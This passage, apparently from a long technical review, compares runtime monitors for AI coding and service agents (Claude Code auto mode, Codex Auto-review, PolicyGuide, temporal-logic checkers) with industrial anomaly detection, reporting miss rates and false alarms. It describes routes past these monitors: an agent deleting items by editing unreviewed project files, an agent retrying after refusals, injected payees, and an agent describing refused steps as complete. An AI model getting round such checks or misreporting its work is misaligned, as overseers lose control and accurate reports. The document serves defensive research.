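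People write the entries in ordinary sentences, much as they would describe the company's systems to a new engineer. The entries can list trusted repositories, domains and storage, the places that hold sensitive data, the people who may see it, and the machines that run live services. If no entry lists the live machines, the classifier treats any machine with "prod" in its name as live.

Like a plant's staff list, this is operational context that can go out of date. A storage location the company has given up stays trusted until someone removes the entry.

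Claude Code has a setup command that drafts the entries from the project's files and from the web hosts, storage locations and command names that appear in recent sessions. The user then accepts or discards the whole draft. This is a limited form of mining, since past runs supply only facts about the environment and a model still judges the actions.

The settings also hold rules, which the classifier applies in order of precedence:

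1. Hard denials block an action whatever the user asked for. The built-in one concerns sending data to places outside the trusted environment.
2. Soft denials block destructive actions, such as a force-push, unless an exception or the user's request overrides them.
3. Exceptions permit routine actions that a soft denial would otherwise catch.
4. Explicit intent overrides any soft denial that remains, but only if the user directly and specifically described the action.

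All four depend on how the classifier interprets ordinary language, so even a hard denial is a model's judgement. A developer's personal exception can also override a soft denial set by the company. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a separate list of prohibitions that ordinary code enforces before the classifier sees the action. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, those prohibitions apply in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts.

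Companies that use auto mode combine the two, judging by the customer accounts Vorwerck (2026) collected for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, prohibit recursive deletion outright. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to checking each call by hand when he works on live infrastructure.

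### The March figures and the problem of consent

Anthropic's first published measurements, from March 2026, used three sets of actions: 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| | Ordinary calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
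|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes false alarms, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. If the filter misses a share m₁ and the reasoning stage wrongly releases a share m₂ of what remains, the overall miss rate is

m = m₁ + (1 − m₁) · m₂.

For the overeager actions, 0.17 = 0.066 + 0.934 · m₂, so m₂ is about 0.11. The reasoning stage cleared about 95% of the false alarms, but it also released about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the leaks that reached it.

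The 17% is uncertain because it amounts to about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly lie between about 9% and 30%. The sample also leaves out any overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to detect too.

Anthropic's diagnosis of the misses matters more than the exact rate. In most of those it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger, such as a deletion or a force-push, but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. The user might have said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) without mentioning a force-push, or might have approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but the drawbacks of every wording it tried outweighed the benefits.

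These errors weaken the claim that a model can read the scope directly from the request. The classifier interpreted the words well enough but had no reliable way to determine which actions they covered. A person writing a policy from the same request would face the same difficulty.

### Auto mode against human reviewers

Even an imperfect monitor may be better than the people it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users were approving 97% of permission prompts, although they rejected 39% of the agent's plans. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

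To compare auto mode with human review, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave auto mode the same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
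|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. The share that testers blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level.

The gap is too large to be chance, but the conditions favoured auto mode. The testers worked in a prepared environment with no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this study, so the 89% can't be weighed against false alarms. Above all, the commands were clearly dangerous, so the study tested whether auto mode recognises danger, which it was already good at, more than whether it can interpret a vague approval.

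Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting live data, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes work themselves, so some of the difference may come from riskier work in the manual sessions.

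### Adding facts about the repository

The result most relevant to operational context came from a two-week trial with Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and looked for ones that auto mode would allow. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks with recommendations, and held back another set for a later test.

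Anthropic's main response was to give the classifier more context. This now includes whether an upload's destination is public, private or trusted. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier also receives the project's git status, which lists the changes the user has not yet saved to the project's history. Anthropic also added rules about which kinds of data may go where. Sending code to the team's private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one may be a leak, and the request often doesn't contain enough information to distinguish the two.

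On the attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This improvement suggests that the added facts were useful in general, not only for the examples Apollo had shared. But Anthropic doesn't report whether the revision also blocked more proper actions, and it made several changes together, so their separate effects are unknown.

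SAIN similarly improved plant monitoring by giving the monitor the plant's current stage. Ordinary software can also report git status reliably, so a model doesn't have to infer it from the conversation.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists difficulties that better context doesn't remove. A monitor needs the user's informed consent, but users don't want interruptions and may leave an agent working for hours or days. Designers also have to decide whether to block a risky change when the agent makes it or wait until the agent is about to run or publish it. Early blocking stops changes that might never do harm, while waiting leaves fewer chances to intervene.

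### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI reached a similar design for its coding agent, Codex, which normally works inside a sandbox that limits the files and network connections it can use. It must ask for approval to go beyond the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that can now give or refuse that approval in the user's place. This agent weighs the user's intent, the surroundings, the security policy and the action's likely effect.

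The two companies disagree mainly over what the reviewer should see. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says the reviewer gets tool results and the agent's visible updates, both of which Anthropic removes from its own reviewer's input.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Those outside the safe tools and project edits | Those that need to leave the sandbox |
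| Agent's prose | Removed | Visible updates included, hidden reasoning left out |
| Tool results | Removed | Relevant ones included |
| Extra facts | Git status and the visibility of upload destinations | The reviewer can make read-only checks, but rarely does |
| Stops the agent after | 3 denials in a row or 20 in total | 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

OpenAI's reviewer can therefore check where a job's name came from, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written. Of the two companies, only Anthropic has published a comparison of both inputs on the same actions with the same model, and it gave no figures.

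In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer alternative. After the other three, it stopped to ask the user, so users were interrupted three times instead of 720.

OpenAI reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. It caught 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and 99.3% of artificial attacks that used planted instructions to run code or extract data. Its 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions can't be compared with Anthropic's 17%, because OpenAI invented its cases and Anthropic took its cases from real sessions. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and they don't expect such a system to offer firm guarantees.

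Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, a testing company, which ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But without a monitor, attacks succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts against recent Claude models, compared with 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto mode therefore had almost no successful attacks to prevent, while Auto-review prevented roughly two thirds of those that would otherwise have worked. The difference in results mostly reflects the agents' models rather than their monitors. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

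### Independent tests

All the measurements so far come from the companies or from tests they arranged. Willison (2026) responded to Anthropic's August results by asking for more independent confirmation. Later that month, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), he reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that gets past auto mode.

Independent tests that focus on consent are much less favourable. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests about four routine tasks, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting old branches of a project. They varied how explicit each request was, how many things it might cover and how much was at stake. For example, a request might be "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", which covered job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s. A fixed rule determined which items each request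 covered. They then examined every action that changed something.

| | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 edits to project files | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

When an agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored item, it often edited the project file that listed the items instead. Auto mode allows project edits without review, so these edits never reached the classifier. Some real projects keep such records in files that the agent can edit, though others may not.

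The 70.3% is harder to dismiss, but the test deliberately put the right and wrong targets side by side, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary work, as Ji and colleagues stress. They suggest that the classifier reacts to how sweeping a command looks and doesn't check whether the user authorised each target. It let through 94% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target and 78% when it was broad. That trend is weak, because the mix of jobs explains part of it and the confidence intervals overlap, although Ji and colleagues state that they don't. The classifier may also have lacked the information it needed, because the agent learned what each job was from tool results, which auto mode removes from the classifier's input.

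Auto mode did far better in the comparison with Tether, probably because a classifier can recognise a harmful side task without deciding exactly what a vague request allows. Ji and colleagues ran their test in April, before the changes that followed Apollo's work.

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, tested a later version in September. They wanted to know what a monitor would allow if an agent asked, including calls that no agent had yet proposed. For 97 tasks from AgentDojo, they generated calls that the task didn't need and offered them to five monitors. Each unneeded call c has a weight w(c): 1 for a harmless read, 3 for a reversible action that affects someone else, 9 for an irreversible action that affects only the user, and 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. A monitor's leakage is the weighted share that it allows:

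leakage = (sum of w(c) over the unneeded calls allowed) / (sum of w(c) over all unneeded calls).

In the following results, Claude Sonnet 5 makes the decisions or writes the policies. CaMeL tracks where each value came from, and AC4A has a model write an access policy for each task. Permission Assistant, like auto mode, has a model judge each call against the request.

| Monitor | Leakage | Legitimate calls refused | Tasks completed without and with the monitor |
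|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 0.08 | 5.4% | 85.6%, 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.09 | 32.3% | 86.6%, 64.9% |
| Progent | 0.10 | 13.3% | 87.6%, 87.6% |
| AC4A | 0.11 | 29.4% | 85.6%, 50.5% |
| Auto mode | 0.30 | 1.3–2.5% | 92.4%, 89.0% |

Auto mode refused the fewest legitimate calls but had the highest leakage of the systems compared, though still not far below the 0.36 that the researchers measured for a simple list of permitted tools with no limits on their arguments. The figures for auto mode are less certain than the others because the researchers had to get Claude Code to propose each call, and it sometimes didn't. AgentDojo's own checks confirm only 27% of the labels, and the rest depend on the researchers' rules about what a task needs.

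One task shows what a model can add. A user asks the agent to read a notice from her landlord and adjust her rent payment to match, and the correct new amount is 1,200. Progent's policy allowed payments of 1,200, 0 and 0.01. Auto mode allowed 1,200 but refused the other two, presumably because no plausible reading of the request leads to either amount.

Permission Assistant had the lowest leakage of the five and auto mode the highest, although both use a model to compare a call with the request. Permission Assistant's model predicts whether the user would permit the call, while auto mode's checks whether the call is dangerous and, if so, whether the user authorised it. If an agent looks up the user's bank balance without being asked, the call can fail Permission Assistant's test but pass auto mode's, because it isn't destructive.

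## Whether agents' work is regular enough for rules

Written and mined rules work only if an agent's future tasks resemble the ones somebody foresaw or recorded. A model that judges each action against the request relies much less on this resemblance. The case for rules therefore depends partly on how repetitive agents' work is.

### Normal activity that keeps changing

The best-known argument against learning what is normal comes from research on computer networks. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why hardly any organisations used machine-learning detectors when researchers had published so many. They argued that machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its training examples, which is how a shop's software recommends books. A detector trained on normal traffic has to pick out things that resemble none of its examples. Unless those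 examples cover everything normal, the detector treats harmless novelty as an attack.

Networks rarely satisfy that condition. The volume of traffic, the length of connections and the mix of programs can all vary enormously within hours, for harmless reasons. Mistakes also matter more than they do in book recommendation. A customer can ignore a poor suggestion, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack may do serious damage. Even a correct alarm shows only that something is unusual, so the analyst still has to work out what happened and whether the organisation allows it. Sommer and Paxson still saw a use for machine learning, but advised researchers to give each detector a narrow task.

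Rules suit a plant much better than a general-purpose agent, because a plant repeats the same operations. The timer at SWaT starts a filter wash every 30 minutes, so seven days of normal operation should include more than 300 washes. An agent may get a request that nobody has made before or will make again. Each request also changes which actions are proper, so a monitor that relies on the record of one task could misjudge the next.

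Some evidence suggests that agent monitors have this problem. Agents completed far fewer tasks when ActGov's policy came from a different benchmark. Zavrak cites a learned detector that wrongly flagged 66.7% of benign data. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined eleven works on detecting compromised or abnormal agents, including TraceAegis and Agent-Sentry. Eight tested changed conditions only in a limited way, such as with new tasks or a different prompt style, and three did not test them at all. None reported a full test of whether its detector still worked on a different benchmark. The published scores are therefore a poor guide to how the detectors would handle unfamiliar work.

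### Plant detectors struggle too

Regular work does not guarantee a good detector. *SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 609 papers that proposed detectors for industrial systems. The average paper used 1.3 datasets and compared its detector with 0.5 others, although it could have been compared with at least six from earlier papers that used the same data and measures. It is therefore often unclear whether a detector would work in another plant.

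The choice of measure can also change which detector looks best. Lamberts and colleagues ran five published detectors on data from SWaT, where attacks take up 12% of the test period. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right 88% of the time. A single long attack makes up 63% of the attack time, so a detector that misses it gets a low score even if it catches most of the others. On one newer measure, alarms raised at random scored better than two of the published detectors.

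The invariant miner of Feng and colleagues did best on many of the measures. But when Lamberts and colleagues plotted the alarms on a timeline, it looked the least usable of the five because it produced so many short false alarms.

Tests by outsiders are harder still. In 2016 and 2017, the Singapore University of Technology and Design invited independent teams to attack SWaT while it was running. Adepu and Mathur (2018) describe in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* how their own detector, Water Defense, performed. It checks invariants, some of them state-aware, that they derived by hand from the plant's design. They ran it inside the plant's controllers, and in 2017 they also ran a copy that used the plant's central data log.

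| Test | Attacks | Detected from the controllers | Detected from the data log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adepu and Mathur's own | 37 | 33 (89%) | Not tested |
| Outside teams, 2016 | 18 | 10 (56%) | Not tested |
| Outside teams, 2017 | 31 | 21 (68%) | 24 (77%) |

Some of the missed attacks were outside the detector's purpose. Six of the eight it missed in 2016 did not disturb the treatment process during the test. One of these blanked the operators' screen.

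The other two missed attacks exposed gaps in the rules. In one, an attacker opened MV301, a valve that normally opens for a filter wash, when no wash was under way. Operational context should reveal this kind of attack, but Adepu and Mathur had not written rules for the section of the plant that handles washing. They also had no rules about the water's chemistry, so they missed an attack on a dosing pump. In 2017 the detector missed all four attacks on the units that pass sensor readings to the controllers, because the controllers went on using the last values they had received, and those values broke no rule.

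Adepu and Mathur saw no false alarms in normal operation after the 2017 event, although they do not count alarms caused by a valve that sometimes sticks. The plant was regular enough for rules, and the in-scope misses of 2016 happened because nobody had written the rules needed to prevent them. Agents' designers would also risk leaving out necessary rules, even if their agents' work were just as regular.

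### Following an agent through a procedure

Many agents do regular work because companies use them for narrow jobs. TraceAegis, for example, learned the usual sequence of calls made by a clinic assistant. Companies often already have written procedures for these jobs. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turns such a procedure into a graph and tracks each customer's request through it.

The researchers used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, each with a written policy. By their count, 54.0% of the telecoms policy's requirements depend on the order of steps, compared with 4.7% for the airline and 3.6% for the retailer. A telecoms agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do and then check that it worked.

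A language model builds the graph once for each company, from the policy and the list of tools. Each node is a step, such as identifying the customer, with a condition that shows when it is complete. Software checks that every node is reachable and that every tool that changes an account has a node authorising its use. The researchers then compared the graphs with the policies by hand.

During a conversation, PolicyGuide works as follows:

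1. Each time the customer sends a message, a second language model, the verifier, reads the conversation and the saved position of every open request.
2. It moves each request forward through the graph until it reaches a step that is not complete. A customer's own choices and consent count as soon as the customer states them, but a fact such as eligibility for a refund counts only if a tool result confirms it.
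3. The agent receives an instruction to carry out the incomplete step.
4. If the agent tries to change an account before the graph allows it, the software removes the call and the verifier sends a correction.

Kang and colleagues also proved when such checks are sufficient. Let P be the set of partial conversations that can still finish in line with the policy. If τ is the conversation so far and e is the agent's next action, then e is a first deviation when

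τ ∈ P but τe ∉ P.

A perfect verifier whose refusals are binding keeps every conversation compliant if and only if it runs before every possible first deviation. A monitor that checks only account changes doesn't meet this condition if the agent can deviate in other ways, such as telling a customer to change a phone setting before diagnosing the fault. PolicyGuide doesn't meet it either, because the agent may take several actions between two customer messages.

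The researchers compared it with PolicyGuard, their earlier system, which checks only proposed changes to accounts. The figures below are the shares of tasks that an agent using GPT-5.4 completed correctly in all four attempts.

| Company | Requirements that depend on order | No monitor | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4.7% | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Retailer | 3.6% | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
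| Telecoms | 54.0% | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

The graph made a large difference only where order mattered. The retailer's gain was small and could have been due to chance. On airline tasks where the agent had to refuse a forbidden change, PolicyGuard did slightly better, scoring 1.00 against 0.92.

On a smaller set of telecoms tasks, Kang and colleagues tested the graph and an external verifier separately and together. The agent scored 0.25 alone and 0.33 with the graph in its instructions. Adding an external verifier raised the score to 0.35 when the verifier had only the policy text, and to 0.68 when it had the graph. The agent therefore needed both an explicit map of the procedure and an external system to track its place in it.

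PolicyGuide resembles SAIN, but its verifier has to infer the current stage from a conversation, whereas SAIN reads a plant's stages from the controller's program. In an audit of 18 failed runs, the researchers traced ten to the verifier transferring the customer too early. SAIN also refuses every request that breaks a rule, while PolicyGuide removes only the first unauthorised change after each customer message. An agent that ignores the correction and immediately repeats the call can therefore get it through.

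### Building the stages from a conversation

PolicyGuide needs a procedure that a company wrote in advance. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tests a monitor that gets its stages from the user's instructions.

In the main test, a user gives an agent a purchasing plan in which some steps depend on others. Over 44 messages, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one, changes what another depends on and mentions finished steps again. The agent should carry out each step once, when the user asks for it and everything it depends on is finished.

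A language model extracts the steps and their dependencies from the plan. Software then gives every step one of four statuses: to do, blocked, done or cancelled. The software marks a step done only when it receives a valid receipt, so the agent's claim to have finished the step is not enough. For each message, a model matches the request to a step.

The researchers varied how strongly this record affected the agent. An episode succeeded only if the agent made no mistakes in any of the 44 turns. These are the success rates for ten-step plans, with 128 episodes behind each figure:

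| How the record reached the agent | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each reply | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only through the conversation | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| As an accurate checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| As an instruction about the current step | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| As a gate that refused improper steps | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Showing the agent an accurate record was often not enough to prevent mistakes. In one episode, the checklist marked an insurance certificate as done. When the user mentioned the certificate again, the agent acknowledged that it was done and then ordered it a second time. The gate blocks such repeat orders whether or not the agent heeds the checklist.

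With reasoning, the gaps narrowed, and the instruction and the gate no longer differed significantly. When DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, reasoned and the plan stated that each step happens once, it succeeded in all 32 of its episodes from the conversation alone. Capable agents may therefore need less help to avoid honest mistakes. These tests always had a cooperative user, so they do not show how the gate would perform against an attacker.

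The gate also depends on matching each message to the right step. When the researchers had another model reword the requests, the matching stayed correct on about 97.7% of turns, but the gate's success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.78. Even a 2.3% error rate adds up to about one mistake per 44-turn episode. A plant monitor that reads the stage from the controller doesn't face this difficulty, because it doesn't have to infer the stage from varied wording.

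Knowing the stage of the work is also not enough to determine what the user wanted. In a version with real software tools, when the user requested a blocked step, the smaller model sometimes carried out the step's prerequisites and then the step itself. The gate allowed each call because each step was eligible by the time the model called it, although the user had not asked for all of them. A stricter gate that also required each call to match the current request stopped this and raised success from 0.88 to 0.96.

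Zhang, Kweon and Han also tried the approach on other benchmarks. A gate built from τ²-bench's airline policy raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 0.39 to 0.54, but made no difference to the smaller model, which rarely attempted the changes that the gate would have blocked. On PM-Bench, an agent has to notice when a cue in ordinary text means it should now act on an earlier intention. A gate that enforced the matching model's judgement blocked about 22 of the smaller model's choices per run, about 17 of which were correct. The success rate was 0.55 with the gate, 0.63 with the conversation alone and 0.72 with a checklist. Zhang, Kweon and Han conclude that enforcement helps when the record is enough to determine whether an action is proper and the agent often gets this wrong.

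### When almost every alarm is false

As the Tether example showed, false alarms can far outnumber real ones when improper behaviour is rare. Let p be the share of actions that are improper, m the miss rate and f the false positive rate. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are real is

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f].

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this to a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a detector flagged all 20, a false positive rate of 0.1% would leave only about 2% of alarms real. The rate would have to fall to 0.001% for two thirds of alarms to be real.

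Plants have the same problem. Feng and colleagues' looser rules had a false positive rate of 0.12% per second at SWaT, so they would wrongly flag about 104 of the 86,400 seconds in a day, or one every 14 minutes if spread evenly. Consecutive flagged seconds would count as a single alarm, but Lamberts and colleagues saw many short alarms, which suggests that grouping would not solve the problem.

For an agent, suppose that one action in 10,000 is improper. This rate is only an illustration, since nobody has a reliable figure for ordinary work. Take auto mode's first published error rates, 0.4% false positives and 17% misses. In a million actions, the monitor would make these decisions:

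| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 improper actions | 83 | 17 |
| 999,900 proper actions | About 4,000 | About 995,900 |

Only 83 of about 4,083 alarms, or 2%, would be real. Catching every improper action would raise this share to only 2.4%. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, or one false alarm per 12,000 proper actions. The share also depends heavily on the assumed rate of improper actions. If one action in 1,000 were improper, about 17% of alarms would be real.

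### Why an agent can tolerate more false alarms

Axelsson cites studies of power station, mill and ship operators suggesting that most would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. If 98% of alarms were false, whoever was on call would probably ignore them all.

A monitor that blocks an agent's call need not alert anyone, because the agent can look for another way to continue. A false alarm may then delay the agent only briefly. Users would still get some interruptions, since at auto mode's rate of 0.4% of proper calls, false alarms alone would reach its limit of 20 refusals in a session after about 5,000 calls.

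Plant operators have less freedom to block actions automatically. Lamberts and colleagues warn that automatically blocking suspicious traffic in an industrial system may do more harm than the suspected attack. If a monitor wrongly stops a pump, water keeps flowing elsewhere in the plant while someone investigates, whereas a wrongly blocked agent can usually wait or try another route.

Retrying works only if the agent knows about the refusal. In the purchasing test, Qwen3.6-35B's replies described the work as complete after 70 of 86 refused steps, but after none of 89 when the gate notified the agent in the same turn. If a task has only one proper route and the monitor misjudges a step on it, the monitor may refuse every attempt for the same reason, and the task fails.

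A retry also gives an improper action another chance to get through. If each attempt independently had a 17% chance, an agent that made up to three attempts would get through about 43% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why limiting repeated refusals is useful for security as well as convenience.

### Which agents are regular enough

Plant methods work best for agents with fixed workflows. A telecoms troubleshooter or a clinic assistant works through stages that its designers can list, and it repeats them often enough for the designers to learn from past runs what is normal in each. The main difficulty is identifying the current stage reliably. Designers can make this easier by having ordinary software record completed steps, as the receipts did in the purchasing test, so that a model has less to infer.

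Airline service and office email are less predictable. The tools and the main dangers stay the same, but customers and colleagues ask for different things in different orders. On the airline tasks, PolicyGuard's checks on proposed changes provided three quarters of PolicyGuide's improvement. Rules about consequential actions are therefore likely to be more useful here than rules about stages, as long as the monitor also gets the facts of each request. Mined rules can help only with familiar requests.

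Rules are hardest to apply to open-ended work, such as general coding, because past runs are a weak guide to what the next request allows. Organisations can still forbid actions that are never proper and label sensitive data, but a model has to judge most of the doubtful cases. Some parts of this work, such as releasing software, may still be regular. When Zhang, Kweon and Han repeated their test with the steps of a release, the gate succeeded in 93% of episodes, while agents with only the conversation or a checklist succeeded in fewer than half. A coding agent's monitor could enforce the order of those steps and leave a model to judge the rest of the session.

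## Whether the monitor can see and trust the context

A rule that an agent needs approval to delete something is useful only if the monitor can find out whether anyone approved. In an industrial plant, the controller and the sensors report such facts continuously. An agent's monitor has to get them from the trace, which may leave them out and may contain text an attacker wrote.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They took runs that other researchers had recorded and replayed them through MonPoly, an existing program that checks logs against written rules. No agent ran during the test, so the results show when a monitor would have raised an alarm, but not how an agent would have responded to a refusal.

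### A rule about earlier events

The rules use metric first-order temporal logic. It is temporal because a rule can refer to earlier events, first-order because a rule can use variables for particular things, such as a file or a payee, and metric because a rule can set time limits. The rule that a destructive action needs an earlier approval is

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a)).

The box means "at every point in the trace" and the diamond means "at some point up to now". Whenever the agent does something destructive to *a*, the trace must already contain an approval of *a*.

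The paper's example comes from STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks in which steps that look harmless individually lead to a harmful last step. In run 395, the agent searches a database, reads from it, calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes something. No rule concerns the search or the reading, so the software passes only two events to the monitor:

- Event 309: approval(395)
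- Event 310: destructive(395)

The approval comes first, so the monitor raises no alarm. In run 0, the agent sends data out with no approval in the log, and the monitor raises an alarm.

Run 395 counts as a miss, although it looks like a success, because every run in STAC is an attack and the monitor raised no alert. The events record the run's number but not what was deleted, so an approval of any other action in the run would also have satisfied the rule. The software also identifies approvals by words such as "confirm" in a tool's name. In this run the agent called such a tool itself, so possibly no person approved anything.

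Identifying approvals by name caused a worse error in an earlier version. The software searched for "ack", short for "acknowledge", and found it inside "Slack". Whenever an agent added someone to a Slack workspace or removed someone from it, the software recorded an approval and suppressed every later alarm in that run. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised detection on Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

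### What five general rules detected

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five rules of this form. They require an earlier approval for:

- destructive actions, such as deleting or cancelling
- removing a protection, such as unlocking a door or disabling a safeguard
- financial commitments, such as transfers
- sending data out, such as by email or upload
- operating or reconfiguring something, such as a device

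The rules flagged the harmful last step in 71.8% of the STAC runs. Kekatos and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with no defence in place. The rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 attacks that had succeeded, but also 36 of the 123 benign runs (29.3%). The researchers consider this false-alarm rate too high for blocking actions, and suggest using the rules to select runs for a person to review.

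The results varied widely with the kind of work:

| AgentDojo tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In banking, the rules detected nearly every attack because they flagged nearly every run. Most customers who ask for help with their accounts want to move money, as attackers do.

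### Missing approvals and times

AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals at all. If approved(a) is never true, the rule that a destructive action needs an earlier approval becomes

□ ∀a ¬destructive(a),

which forbids every destructive action. The other four rules collapse in the same way. The monitor was therefore only recognising risky kinds of action, and as the paper acknowledges, a list of keywords would have reached the same verdicts.

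Better logging would not have helped, because the user in AgentDojo sends only one message, at the start of each run, and so can't reply to approve what the agent proposes. STAC allows replies, but the user clearly grants permission before the harmful step in only three of its 483 runs.

Approvals are common where users can give them. Kekatos and colleagues also examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, the forerunner of the customer-service benchmark used to test PolicyGuide. Its agents must get the customer's confirmation before changing an account, and 52.5% of the runs contain an explicit permission before a change. τ-bench contains no attacks, so they could not measure detection on it. Nobody has tested rules about approvals on data that contain both approvals and attacks, so the poor results on AgentDojo don't show that such rules fail.

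None of the attack benchmarks records the time of an event either, so the researchers wrote their own short logs to test time limits. One rule allows an agent to send data out only if someone consented within the past 24 hours. The monitor allowed a transfer 12 hours after consent, flagged an identical one at 48 hours, and allowed another 10 hours after fresh consent. Such rules could also express the 30-minute timer for SWaT's filter washes, which the mined rules could not because each covers only a single second. But the researchers wrote the logs to fit the rules, so the test shows what the language can express, not how well such rules detect attacks.

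### Checking where a payee came from

The recorded runs do contain some history that a rule can use. In two of AgentDojo's banking runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the benign run, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice and the money goes to an account in the user's transaction history. In the attacked run, the money goes to an account that appears only in the text of an email. Both runs call the same tools in the same order, so a monitor has to compare the payee with the past transactions to distinguish them.

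Kekatos and colleagues therefore replaced the general rule about money with one about the particular payee p:

□ ∀p (transfer(p) → ◆ known_payee(p)).

A payee is known if the account has already appeared in a sender or recipient field. A similar rule for email requires the recipient to have appeared in a contact field, such as a meeting's participant list. The table compares each specific rule with the general rule it replaced.

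| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any financial commitment | 79.2% | 11 of 25 (44.0%) |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 6 of 25 (24.0%) |
| Office work: any sending of data | 42.5% | 7 of 46 (15.2%) |
| Office work: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 5 of 46 (10.9%) |

(These figures are for one rule at a time, so they can't be compared with the earlier results for all five rules together.)

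The payee rule removed nearly half of the false alarms in banking but missed some attacks that the general rule caught. The size of this reduction is uncertain because it was measured on only 25 benign runs. Across the recorded runs of all the models, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 benign banking runs, and the recipient rule removed 37 in 1,376 benign office runs. Neither rule can add false alarms, because each flags only actions that the general rule would also have flagged.

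The payee rule is still far too imprecise for ordinary use. If one banking run in 1,000 contained a successful attack, about 0.3% of the payee rule's alarms would be real, compared with about 0.2% under the general rule.

Kekatos and colleagues propose requiring an approval for the exact payee and amount, but they could not test this because none of the 1,545 banking runs they searched contained an approval.

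### When an attacker supplies the history

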